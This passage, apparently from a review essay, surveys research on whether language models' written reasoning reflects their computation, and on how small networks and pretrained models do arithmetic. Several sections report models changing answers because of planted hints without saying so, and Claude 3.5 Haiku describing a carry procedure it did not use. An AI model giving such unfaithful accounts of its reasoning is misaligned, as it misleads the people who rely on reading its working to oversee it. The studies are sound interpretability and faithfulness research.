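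Editing the text may overstate how much a model uses its internal representation of a step. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, had Qwen3-4B follow chains of invented facts, writing down the name it reached at each step. Changing a written name switched the answer to the predicted one in 88.2% of cases. They then left the text unchanged and replaced the activations at that step, at one layer, with those from a run in which the model had written the other name. This switched the answer in 76.9% of cases.

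They conclude that text edits overstate dependence, and the gap was widest on the easiest problems, at 20 percentage points. Some of that gap may come from the method, because copying in activations for the original fact in the prompt, which they treat as the technique's upper limit, worked only 83% of the time. Another way to test dependence is to hide steps. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* found that hiding a pair of written carry steps disrupted the final model's answers more than hiding random pairs.

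### Cutting the working short

Another approach is to stop the model partway through and make it answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this after every sentence, for three models on mathematics, logic and science problems. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in the answer it gives after $i$ sentences, the "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the biggest jump,

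$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

Google's Gemma 4 26B often reached the boundary after 13–23% of its working, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. After that point, the forced answer hardly changed, even though the models went on to question and recheck their answers.

They tested the two parts separately by slightly raising or lowering some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's working on competition problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs if the changes came before the boundary and in 95% if the changes came after it. They call the later part "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

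That conclusion seems too strong. The model kept its answer only 72% of the time when half of the later numbers were changed, so the later text can affect the result. Even a useful recheck leaves the answer unchanged if it finds no mistake. The comparison also favours the conclusion somewhat, because the runs with early changes contained no later text that could have helped the model recover. The experiment included only problems on which working made a large difference, so its figures don't measure how often models write working they don't need.

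In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared easier and harder questions using DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in a model's working, they tried to predict its final answer in three ways: forcing the model to answer, having another language model read the text so far, and using a probe, a small classifier trained to read the answer from the model's activations. If the probe can predict the answer long before the other language model can, the model being tested is writing as though it were still deciding.

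This happened mostly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge where many questions require only recall. The probe was accurate almost from the start, while the reader could not identify the answer until later, and then caught up quickly. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the two accuracies rose as the working went on, with 0 meaning they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. A probe can pick up information the model never uses, but forced answers showed the same pattern.

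Some of the working on MMLU was genuine. DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation in 4.5% of steps when the probe's confidence was not high throughout, compared with 2.0% when it was. These shifts therefore often accompany real uncertainty, although Boppana and colleagues found that neither the text nor the activations consistently changed first.

The studies seem to disagree about the effect of model size. Xin found that larger models depend more on their working, while Boppana and colleagues found that the answer was readable earlier in larger models. I think the simplest way to reconcile these findings is that a model's dependence on its working is determined by whether it could answer without it.

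Larger models can recall more facts outright, but none of the models Xin tested could track four swaps without writing them down. A student may add two-digit numbers without using the carries it writes down, but still need them for ten-digit numbers. Trainers should therefore test whether a student relies on its written working by using problems too long for it to solve without any.

When the answer depends on the working, the text is part of the mechanism. Suppose a student writes down each carry, and changing a written carry from 0 to 1 raises the next digit by one and correctly updates any digits further left that this affects. At the level of detail set out earlier, that student is doing column addition, with the carries stored in text instead of activations. How it gets from 7 + 8 to 15 within a single step is still unknown.

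### Planting a hint

Hint tests change the question rather than the written working. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question normally, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably caused the switch, so an accurate description of the model's reasoning would mention the hint.

The best-known version is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), which used six kinds of hint on questions from MMLU and GPQA. Its main results, as reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), were that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the share in which the model acknowledged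 the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the standard for acknowledgement was broader. The standard can change the score a great deal. When Young scored the same cases in two ways, the overall rate was 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and 82.6% with a keyword search backed up by a panel of other models. For the professor hint, the rates were 53.9% and 97.3%. The keyword search accepted any mention of the professor's opinion, whereas Claude judged whether the reasoning relied on it.

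Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, therefore counted only working that recorded a decision to follow the cue. Their cues either summarised the user's preferences, such as political leanings, or left the model to infer them from raw material such as emails. They placed each cue either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and less often when the cue came from a tool. The difference between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. A model can therefore disclose its reasons often in the standard test but much less often when it gathers its own information.

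Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that leaving out a hint makes working incomplete, not unfaithful. Any short text has to leave out most of what a network computes. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the working that failed the hint test was faithful by other measures. Giving models more computation when they answered raised the share of working that mentioned the hint, to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that an unmentioned hint can change what the model writes in its working, and thereby change its answer.

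They are right that an omission does not make the remaining steps false. But if the professor's remark decided the answer, someone who reads the working to find out why the model chose B has been misled, whatever we call the failure. The more serious limit for arithmetic is that a hint test checks only for the cause that the researchers planted. Claude 3.5 Haiku was given no hint, and its account of carrying the 1 was still wrong about how it had added the numbers.

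### Certifying an answer however the model found it

For many purposes, it does not matter whether the written working shows how the model reached its answer, because a reader who can check the steps does not have to trust the model. If every step in a written column addition of 36 and 59 is valid, then the answer of 95 is correct, even if the model reached it by estimating.

Written working can be checked most rigorously when it is a formal proof that a computer can verify. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by writing proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every inference follows from fixed rules. People had first translated the problems into Lean. Someone has to confirm that such a translation matches the original problem, but checking the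 proof requires no knowledge of the model.

For the same reason, the check doesn't show what mechanism produced the proof. Lean would accept the same proof from a model that reasoned its way to each line, from one that tried thousands of variations until something worked, or from a person, so its verdict can't distinguish between them. The difficulty of the problem does rule out mechanisms too weak to produce such a proof, but that evidence comes from what the model achieved.

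Checking an answer gives certainty about that answer only, while knowing that a student uses column addition would support a prediction about sums that nobody has checked. This prediction may not be worth much if a program can check every answer before anyone uses it, because the program will catch the failures anyway. It is worth more for tasks like the pneumonia model's, where no program can check a decision about a patient at the time the doctor has to make it.

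Learned checkers such as *LeanPRM* could extend step-by-step checking to arguments in ordinary language, which Lean cannot process. But a learned checker only predicts whether a proof is valid, so people who rely on it need some reason to believe that its predictions depend on the proof's logic and not its style.

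## Small networks trained on arithmetic and read from their weights

Researchers can study a model's weights and activations instead of reading what it writes. They have used this approach to work out almost all of the computation in a few small networks, each trained on one or two arithmetic tasks. The training data contained only problems and answers, not procedures, so these networks also show which mechanisms ordinary training produces.

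### Adding on a clock face

The best-studied task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour clock. One way to compute this is to place the hours 30° apart and add their angles. The 10 is at 300° and the 3 is at 90°, which add up to 390°. That is one full turn plus 30°, or 1 o'clock.

A network can store an angle as its cosine and sine, and two identities from school trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of a sum:

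$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta, \qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

For 10 and 3, the cosines are 0.5 and 0, and the sines are −0.87 and 1. The identities give 0.87 and 0.5, which are the cosine and sine of 30°.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in a one-layer transformer that they had trained to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113. The network gives every candidate answer $c$ a score and picks the highest. The scores closely follow

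$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113},$$

where $\alpha_k$ sets how much each term counts. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The number $k$ is a frequency: it says how many times the numbers go around the circle before they return to 0.

One frequency alone separates the answers poorly. On the twelve-hour clock, the right answer to 10 + 3 is 1 o'clock, which scores 1, but 12 and 2 both score 0.87. A second circle, on which each hour is a step of 150° instead of 30°, widens the gap. 12 and 2 score −0.87 on it, so their totals are 0, while the right answer totals 2 and no other hour totals more than 1. With 113 numbers, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998 at $k = 1$, which leaves almost no margin. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these count equally, the right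 answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

### Testing the account

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They then looked for the circles at each stage of the computation. The embedding, the list of numbers the network starts from for each input, consisted almost entirely of waves at six of the 56 possible frequencies. The later stages made significant use of five of those six.

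The MLP layer has 512 units called neurons. The weights that turn the neurons' activity into scores were almost exactly a combination of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The researchers measured the neurons' activity along the ten matching directions. In each direction, the cosine or sine of $w_k(a+b)$ that the method requires accounted for 93–98% of the variation.

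A network could contain such waves without using them, so Nanda and colleagues ran ablations, which remove part of a network's computation to see what depends on it. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' activity halved the loss, and removing only those directions raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability.

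Deleting everything that the account leaves out is a demanding test, because the network would have got worse if the account had missed something important. But the account described what enters and leaves the MLP layer without explaining how the neurons turn those inputs into outputs, as Yip, Agrawal and colleagues pointed out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024).

### How the mechanism changed during training

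Early in training, the network got all of its training problems right but did badly on problems it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen problems rose quickly to almost 100%. Researchers call this "grokking", and it looks like a sudden discovery if you look only at the accuracy.

Knowing the final mechanism let Nanda and colleagues trace how it developed. Throughout training, they measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training problems without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network was memorising and the five frequencies played no part. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied increasingly on the clock method, while its loss on both training and unseen problems stayed flat. Its performance on unseen problems jumped afterwards, as it shed what it had memorised.

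For about 8,000 passes, the mechanism was changing while the usual measures of performance hardly moved, so a trainer who watched only those measures would have missed the change. The researchers could build better measures only because they had already worked out the algorithm, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

The networks made the switch only when trained with weight decay, a standard setting that pushes weights towards zero, or some similar pressure. The clock method works with smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. Chance also plays a part. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) found that frequencies compete within each neuron, and that which one wins depends on their strength and alignment at the start of training.

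### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition that wraps around at 59. They used the name "Clock" for the method described above, and found that some networks seemed to use a different one, which they called the "Pizza".

The Pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15° from the centre. The midpoint of 7 and 6, which also add up to 1, lies at 195°, on the same line through the centre but in the opposite direction. Doubling either angle and ignoring full turns gives 30°, which is 1 o'clock. Each answer has its own line, and the regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza.

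The weakness of this method is that midpoints can fall close to the centre, where the slices meet. The midpoint of 7 and 6 is 0.97 of the way out to the rim, but that of 10 and 3 is only 0.26 of the way. Numbers on opposite sides have their midpoint exactly at the centre, so 9 + 3 and 10 + 4 look identical even though the answers are 12 and 2. The score at each frequency therefore has an extra factor that depends on the difference between the inputs:

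$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but at $k = 1$ two numbers 29 apart keep less than 3% of the signal. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one can be close together on another. For example, on a circle where each step is twice as long, the same two numbers are almost next to each other.

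Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing most of the circles from the embeddings. A Pizza network with one circle left got 32.8% of problems right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular differences between the inputs. With three circles it got 91.4%. A Clock network with three circles got every problem right, and its accuracy did not depend on the difference between the inputs.

They also devised two measures for sorting networks automatically. One, gradient symmetricity, compares how a score responds to small changes in the embedding of $a$ and in that of $b$. A Pizza network adds the two embeddings, so the responses should be the same. In a Clock network, the effect of changing one number depends on the other, so the responses generally differ. Gradient symmetricity was 99.4% for the typical Pizza network and 33.4% for the typical Clock network.

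The other measure is distance irrelevance. If $L_{i,j}$ is the score that the network gives the right answer to $i + j$, it is

$$q = \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{d}\operatorname{std}_i\,(L_{i,\,i+d})}{\operatorname{std}_{i,j}\,(L_{i,j})},$$

where $p$ is 59 and std is the standard deviation. The top line measures how much the score varies among problems with the same difference $d$. If the difference determines the score completely, $q$ is 0. The two networks had values of 0.17 (Pizza) and 0.85 (Clock).

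The network's design affects which method it learns in training. The Clock method multiplies two inputs, which is easiest in the attention layer, while the Pizza method needs little more than averages and absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute. Zhong and colleagues blended normal attention with a fixed version that treats all positions alike. Networks with mostly normal attention tended to learn the Clock method, and those with mostly fixed attention tended to learn the Pizza method. Wider networks needed a larger share of normal attention before they switched from Pizza to Clock. All the networks in this comparison answered perfectly.

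Neither description covers most of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6–12% of those with two to four layers, arranged numbers in clean circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later work.

### Are these one algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clocks and Pizzas are two versions of a single algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can split one modular sum into smaller ones. On a twelve-hour clock, the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 are enough to identify an hour. For 10 + 3, both remainders are 1. The hours that leave 1 when divided by 3 are 1, 4, 7 and 10, and of these only 1 also leaves 1 when divided by 4, so the answer is 1 o'clock.

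Since 113 is prime, it has no such groups, but a neuron can respond to an approximate one. At frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are next to each other on the circle, because 14 × 8 is one less than 113. A neuron at this frequency might respond strongly to 40, 48 and 56 and less to numbers further around. Neurons at other frequencies respond to other groups, and the right answer is where the groups overlap.

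This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If a network uses $m$ randomly chosen frequencies for addition that wraps around at $n$, then the right answer beats every other by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For $n = 113$, four frequencies give at least an even chance of a margin above 0.4. Increasing $n$ tenfold raises the number of frequencies needed to only six. The number of frequencies grew this slowly in trained Clocks, Pizzas and plain MLP networks. When the numbers wrapped around at 66, which has exact groups, all the designs preferred frequencies that matched those groups.

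McCracken and colleagues compare the two methods to programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. On this view, Zhong and colleagues were right about the details, but the two methods are still the same algorithm.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to the neurons at one frequency, including in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the inputs formed a filled disc like the one in the Pizza method, and two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation. Hundreds of other trained networks showed the same similarity. They conclude that the pure Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

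This dispute is about facts as well as words. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the networks labelled Clocks begin much as Pizzas do. But the two groups differed greatly in gradient symmetricity, so their computations must differ somewhere, perhaps in the small part of the activity that the disc doesn't capture.

Scores can mislead too. In a network with the fixed attention that favours Pizzas, Yip and colleagues found that the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the scores, while the Pizza formula explained 86%. A researcher who looked only at the scores could easily have classified this network as a Clock. The neurons also carried a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which strengthened the signal for nearly opposite numbers.

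I think the useful level of detail depends on what someone wants to predict. The shared description is enough to predict how many frequencies a network needs, whichever label the network has. But predicting that a Pizza network will fail on particular differences when most of its circles are removed requires treating the two methods as separate.

Work on other operations shows that a correct algorithm can easily go unrecognised. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they only seemed to because earlier analysis looked for waves across the numbers in their usual order. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is written as a power of the same base, because the exponents add. When numbers wrap around at 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$,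 which is 5. When the numbers are reordered by their exponents, the familiar clock algorithm appears.

Researchers can also mistake a different algorithm for a familiar one. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis of modular addition to other operations, including rearrangements of a list. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues later studied networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and found a method based on groups instead.

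### Addition with carries

These networks treat each number as a single symbol, so they have no columns or carries. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) studies ordinary five-digit addition in a one-layer transformer that reads and writes one digit at a time. Like a language model, the transformer has to write the leading digit first.

Quirke and Barez found that the network computes each digit of the answer separately. For the thousands digit, one attention head adds the two thousands digits and ignores any carry. Another checks whether the hundreds digits add up to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less. A third checks whether the tens digits add up to 10 or more without a carry. This gives 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and they suggest that the MLP layer has memorised the right digit for each, though they did not prove this. Ablating the head that adds the digits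 raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7 on problems without carries, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

A network that works this way can pass a carry through one column whose digits add up to 9, but not through two in a row, so it should add 45 + 55 correctly but have trouble with 445 + 555. Quirke and Barez predicted this weakness from their analysis and then confirmed it.

The network's error rate is also consistent with this. On random five-digit sums, a rule that looks only this far ahead fails about 1.35% of the time, and the network was about 99% accurate. The simplified carry rule, which never passes a carry through a 9, would fail on about 17%.

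For *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, the same researchers and a colleague trained 46 networks, mostly with two or three layers, and added more long carries to the training problems. Twenty-nine of the networks made fewer than ten errors in a million problems. The networks label each column 1 if it certainly produces a carry, 0 if it certainly does not, and U (uncertain) if its digits add up to 9. The carry into a column is given by the nearest label to its right that is not U. In 157 + 248, the tens column is labelled U and the units column is labelled 1, so 1 carries into the hundreds.

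An automated search found the same set of steps in all 27 of the accurate networks trained on addition or on both operations. The networks differed in which attention heads carried out each step and in the amount of duplication. In one five-digit network, the researchers kept the 48 of 152 components that the search had identified and replaced the rest with their average values. The network kept 94% of its accuracy, but lost all of it when they kept 48 random components instead. In a harsher test, they kept the identified components and replaced the rest with values from other problems, and the network kept 62%. The 48 components therefore produce most of the network's accuracy, but this explanation of how it works is probably incomplete.

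These networks compute the correct carry into each column and use it to get that column's digit. This counts as column addition unless the definition also requires computing each carry from the previous one, from right to left.

Other designs divide the work of addition differently. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, studied two-layer networks that read the whole problem at once. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. The second layer's attention identifies which columns need a carry, and its MLP adds the carried 1.

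*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) uses similar steps, but it first asserts that transformers follow the human strategy and then looks for those steps in the network. That order carries some risk because any accurate network must account for digit sums and carries in some form. Finding signs of them is therefore weaker evidence than predicting an unexpected failure, as Quirke and Barez did.

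### From an explanation to a proof

A proof can cover every possible input, while ablations and predicted failures test an explanation only on a sample of problems. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small networks to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. The networks had to name the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, which is a simpler task than addition.

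The simplest proof is to run the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% over 151 networks, but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. It becomes infeasible for longer lists, since ten numbers would allow about $10^{18}$ inputs.

Knowing the mechanism makes most of this work unnecessary. The network has a single attention head, which gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the weight. A number's position in the list makes almost no difference.

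Because attention takes a weighted average, the network can do no worse on a mixed list than on the worst of certain simpler lists. For example, if it is right on 50, 3, 3, 8 and 50, 17, 17, 8, in any order, it must also be right on 50, 3, 17, 8. A proof therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers. This takes about $2^{25}$ operations, about four million times fewer, and still guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

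Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation. One treats all numbers well below the largest as a single group and assumes the worst case for them. It takes about $2^{21}$ operations but guarantees only 70.2% accuracy. Without a technique for handling sums of uneven terms, the guarantee falls to 34.9%, and some other versions guarantee almost nothing.

Gross and colleagues found that proofs usually guaranteed higher accuracy when the explanation they relied on matched the network more closely, even among proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents such proofs as a way to grade explanations by how much accuracy the proofs guarantee and how much computation they take. Checking every input gives the best guarantee without any understanding of the network, so a high guarantee is evidence about the mechanism only if the proof is short.

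### Why small errors limit the proofs

An explanation never matches a trained network exactly, so a proof based on one has to allow for the worst effect the mismatch could have. Suppose 100 parts of a network each differ from the explanation by up to 0.01. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel out and total around 0.1. Without information about how the errors combine, a proof has to allow for a total of 1.

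In the networks that Gross and colleagues studied, one simple pattern described how attention depends on the numbers. It was about 620 times as strong as the next pattern, so it was a very good approximation on its own. But the pattern comes from multiplying several matrices. When the researchers approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors cancel in a real network, which would make the problem worse as networks get deeper.

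Yip and colleagues met a similar problem when they explained the MLP layer of a Pizza network. The layer has to double an angle, and they found that its neurons do this by approximating an integral, the area under a curve:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(w_k c+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

Each neuron applies ReLU to its input, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, at its own value of $\phi$, and together the rectangles approximate the area. The right-hand side is the score that the Clock method needs. The factor that weakens some Pizza scores multiplies the whole sum.

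With this explanation, the researchers could calculate an upper bound on the layer's error from the weights alone, without trying every pair of inputs. For the four frequencies in their main network, the bounds were 48–70% of the size of the integral, while the actual errors were 3–5%. The bounds are loose because the proof adds up the largest possible error for each rectangle. Rectangles that are too tall partly offset others that are too short, but the researchers found no quick way to account for this. Their result also covers only how well the layer approximates the integral, so it does not guarantee the accuracy of the whole network.

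Since then, researchers have obtained useful guarantees for modular addition and some related operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies a more practical obstacle to proving such guarantees for larger models, which is that people have had to write the proofs by hand.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proposes designing or modifying networks so that a computer can do more of the checking. A program called a solver compares a circuit, the part of the network that handles the task, with a reference program. The solver either confirms that the two make the same decision on every input in a stated range or returns an input on which they differ. This would catch a carry rule that fails only on rare sums, if those sums are in the range.

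## How pretrained language models add

Language models learn to add during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict ordinary text. Pretraining favours any method that improves next-token prediction, so it does not specify how a model should do arithmetic. The resulting models are many thousands of times larger than the networks whose workings researchers have deduced almost completely from the weights. Studies of pretrained models therefore usually begin by looking for the small part of the model that does the arithmetic.

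### Finding and scoring a circuit

Nikankin and colleagues looked for arithmetic circuits in four pretrained models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. ("8B" means 8 billion weights.) Each problem applied one of the four basic operations to two numbers from 0 to 300, as in "226 − 68 =". Every answer was a single token, so the model had to calculate it in one pass, without writing out any steps.

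They located the important components by activation patching. To test one component, they ran the model on an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded the component's output. They then ran the model on "226 − 68 =" with the recorded output in place of the normal one. If the component matters, the probability of 158 should fall or the probability of 38 should rise. Their measure combines the two effects:

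$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{q_{38}}{p_{38}} + \frac{p_{158}}{q_{158}}\right) - 1,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of each answer before and after the replacement. A component with no effect scores 0. They repeated this for every attention head and MLP layer at every position in the text.

Llama3-8B needed only six attention heads for addition and 20 for multiplication. Three heads served all four arithmetic operations, and each copied one token (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the last position. The MLP layers at that position then produced the answer, which a probe could read there from about layer 16 of 32.

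To score the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues kept its components and replaced everything else with average values from many arithmetic problems. A language model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. Let $\mathrm{NL}$ be the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token. The circuit's "faithfulness" is

$$F = \frac{\mathrm{NL}(\text{circuit}) - \mathrm{NL}(\text{nothing kept})}{\mathrm{NL}(\text{whole model}) - \mathrm{NL}(\text{nothing kept})}.$$

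A circuit that does as well as the whole model scores 1. The arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B averaged 0.96 over the four operations.

Nikankin and colleagues describe this as 96% of the model's performance, but the figure doesn't measure the share of problems the circuit gets right. If the correct answer, 158, has a logit of 19.6 and 157 has the highest logit, 20, then $\mathrm{NL}$ is 0.98 even though the model answers 157.

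### A bag of heuristics

Addition depends mostly on a small share of the neurons in the MLP layers. Keeping 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers, about 1.5% of the total, was enough for high faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers, and many plots showed simple patterns.

One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Another responds to subtractions whose answer is a multiple of 8. A third responds when the two numbers are equal, and raises the logit of 0. Other neurons detect a property of just one of the two numbers, such as whether it is even, and later layers can use this information.

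The researchers counted a neuron as implementing a heuristic if its strongest responses covered at least 60% of the problems that fit the heuristic. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation implemented at least one heuristic.

None of these rules identifies an answer alone, but a few together can. For 226 − 68, the first rule above leaves the 31 numbers from 150 to 180. A rule for answers with a 5 in the tens place reduces these to ten, and a rule for even answers reduces them to five. Of those five, only 158 fits a rule for answers with a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the model, each rule raises the logits of all the answers that fit it, and the model chooses the answer with the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules contribute independently and in no particular order.

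They tested the idea with two kinds of ablation. First, they removed all the neurons for one heuristic. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that fit the heuristic, and by less on problems that did not. Then they chose a single problem, worked out which heuristics should apply to it, and removed neurons from those heuristics. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply.

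These tests show that the neurons help the model output the answer, but they give less evidence of how it computes that answer. A neuron can respond to answers between 150 and 180 only if it, or something earlier in the model, has estimated the answer. Removing the neuron lowers the logit of 158 whatever method produced that estimate.

In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker. The model therefore seems to fail because its heuristics respond unreliably or support the right answer too weakly, rather than because it has too few of them for some problems.

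Nikankin and colleagues used published copies of Pythia-6.9B from throughout its training to trace how the heuristics developed. They compared copies from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. The final heuristics appeared gradually. At each stage, the heuristics that lasted to the end supplied an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage, so they found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism. The small modular-addition network, by contrast, memorised its training problems before it switched to the Clock algorithm.

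### Size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues described Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths for computing 36 + 59 in terms of features, which are activation patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable properties. To find out what a feature responded to, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and plotted which sums activated the feature.

In the path that estimates the size of the sum, a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 leads to a feature for sums near 92. In the path for the last digit, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

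This process doesn't need a step that carries a 1, because any size estimate between 90 and 100 is enough to select 95 over 85.

The model also uses the addition-table feature outside arithmetic problems. In one academic citation, the feature helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

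The model nevertheless described its method as column addition with a carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues traced the 95 in the same conversation and found the two paths again. They propose that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but developed its method of adding separately as training adjusted its weights. If so, the model would probably have given the same description whatever method it had used.

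### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models got right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. They found that the activations for a number $a$ closely follow

$$h(a) \approx C\left[\,a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\ \ \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]^{\top},$$

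where $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model. This places each number on a straight line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. One circle and a line together make a helix, or spiral, so the researchers call the whole shape a generalised helix.

One test of whether GPT-J uses the helix gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted activations for the right one. Real activations raised the right answer's logit by up to 8.34, and activations predicted by the helix formula raised it by up to 7.21. Those predicted by a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by at most 3.09. The helix worked less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it probably doesn't capture everything the model represents about numbers.

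Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by the Clock algorithm. For 36 + 59, 36 is 0.6 of the way around the ten-number circle and 59 is 0.9 of the way. Together they make one and a half turns, which corresponds to a last digit of 5. On the hundred-number circle, 0.36 and 0.59 add to 0.95, which indicates the size of the sum. The ten-number and hundred-number circles therefore hold much the same information as the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the two accounts may partly describe the same mechanism.

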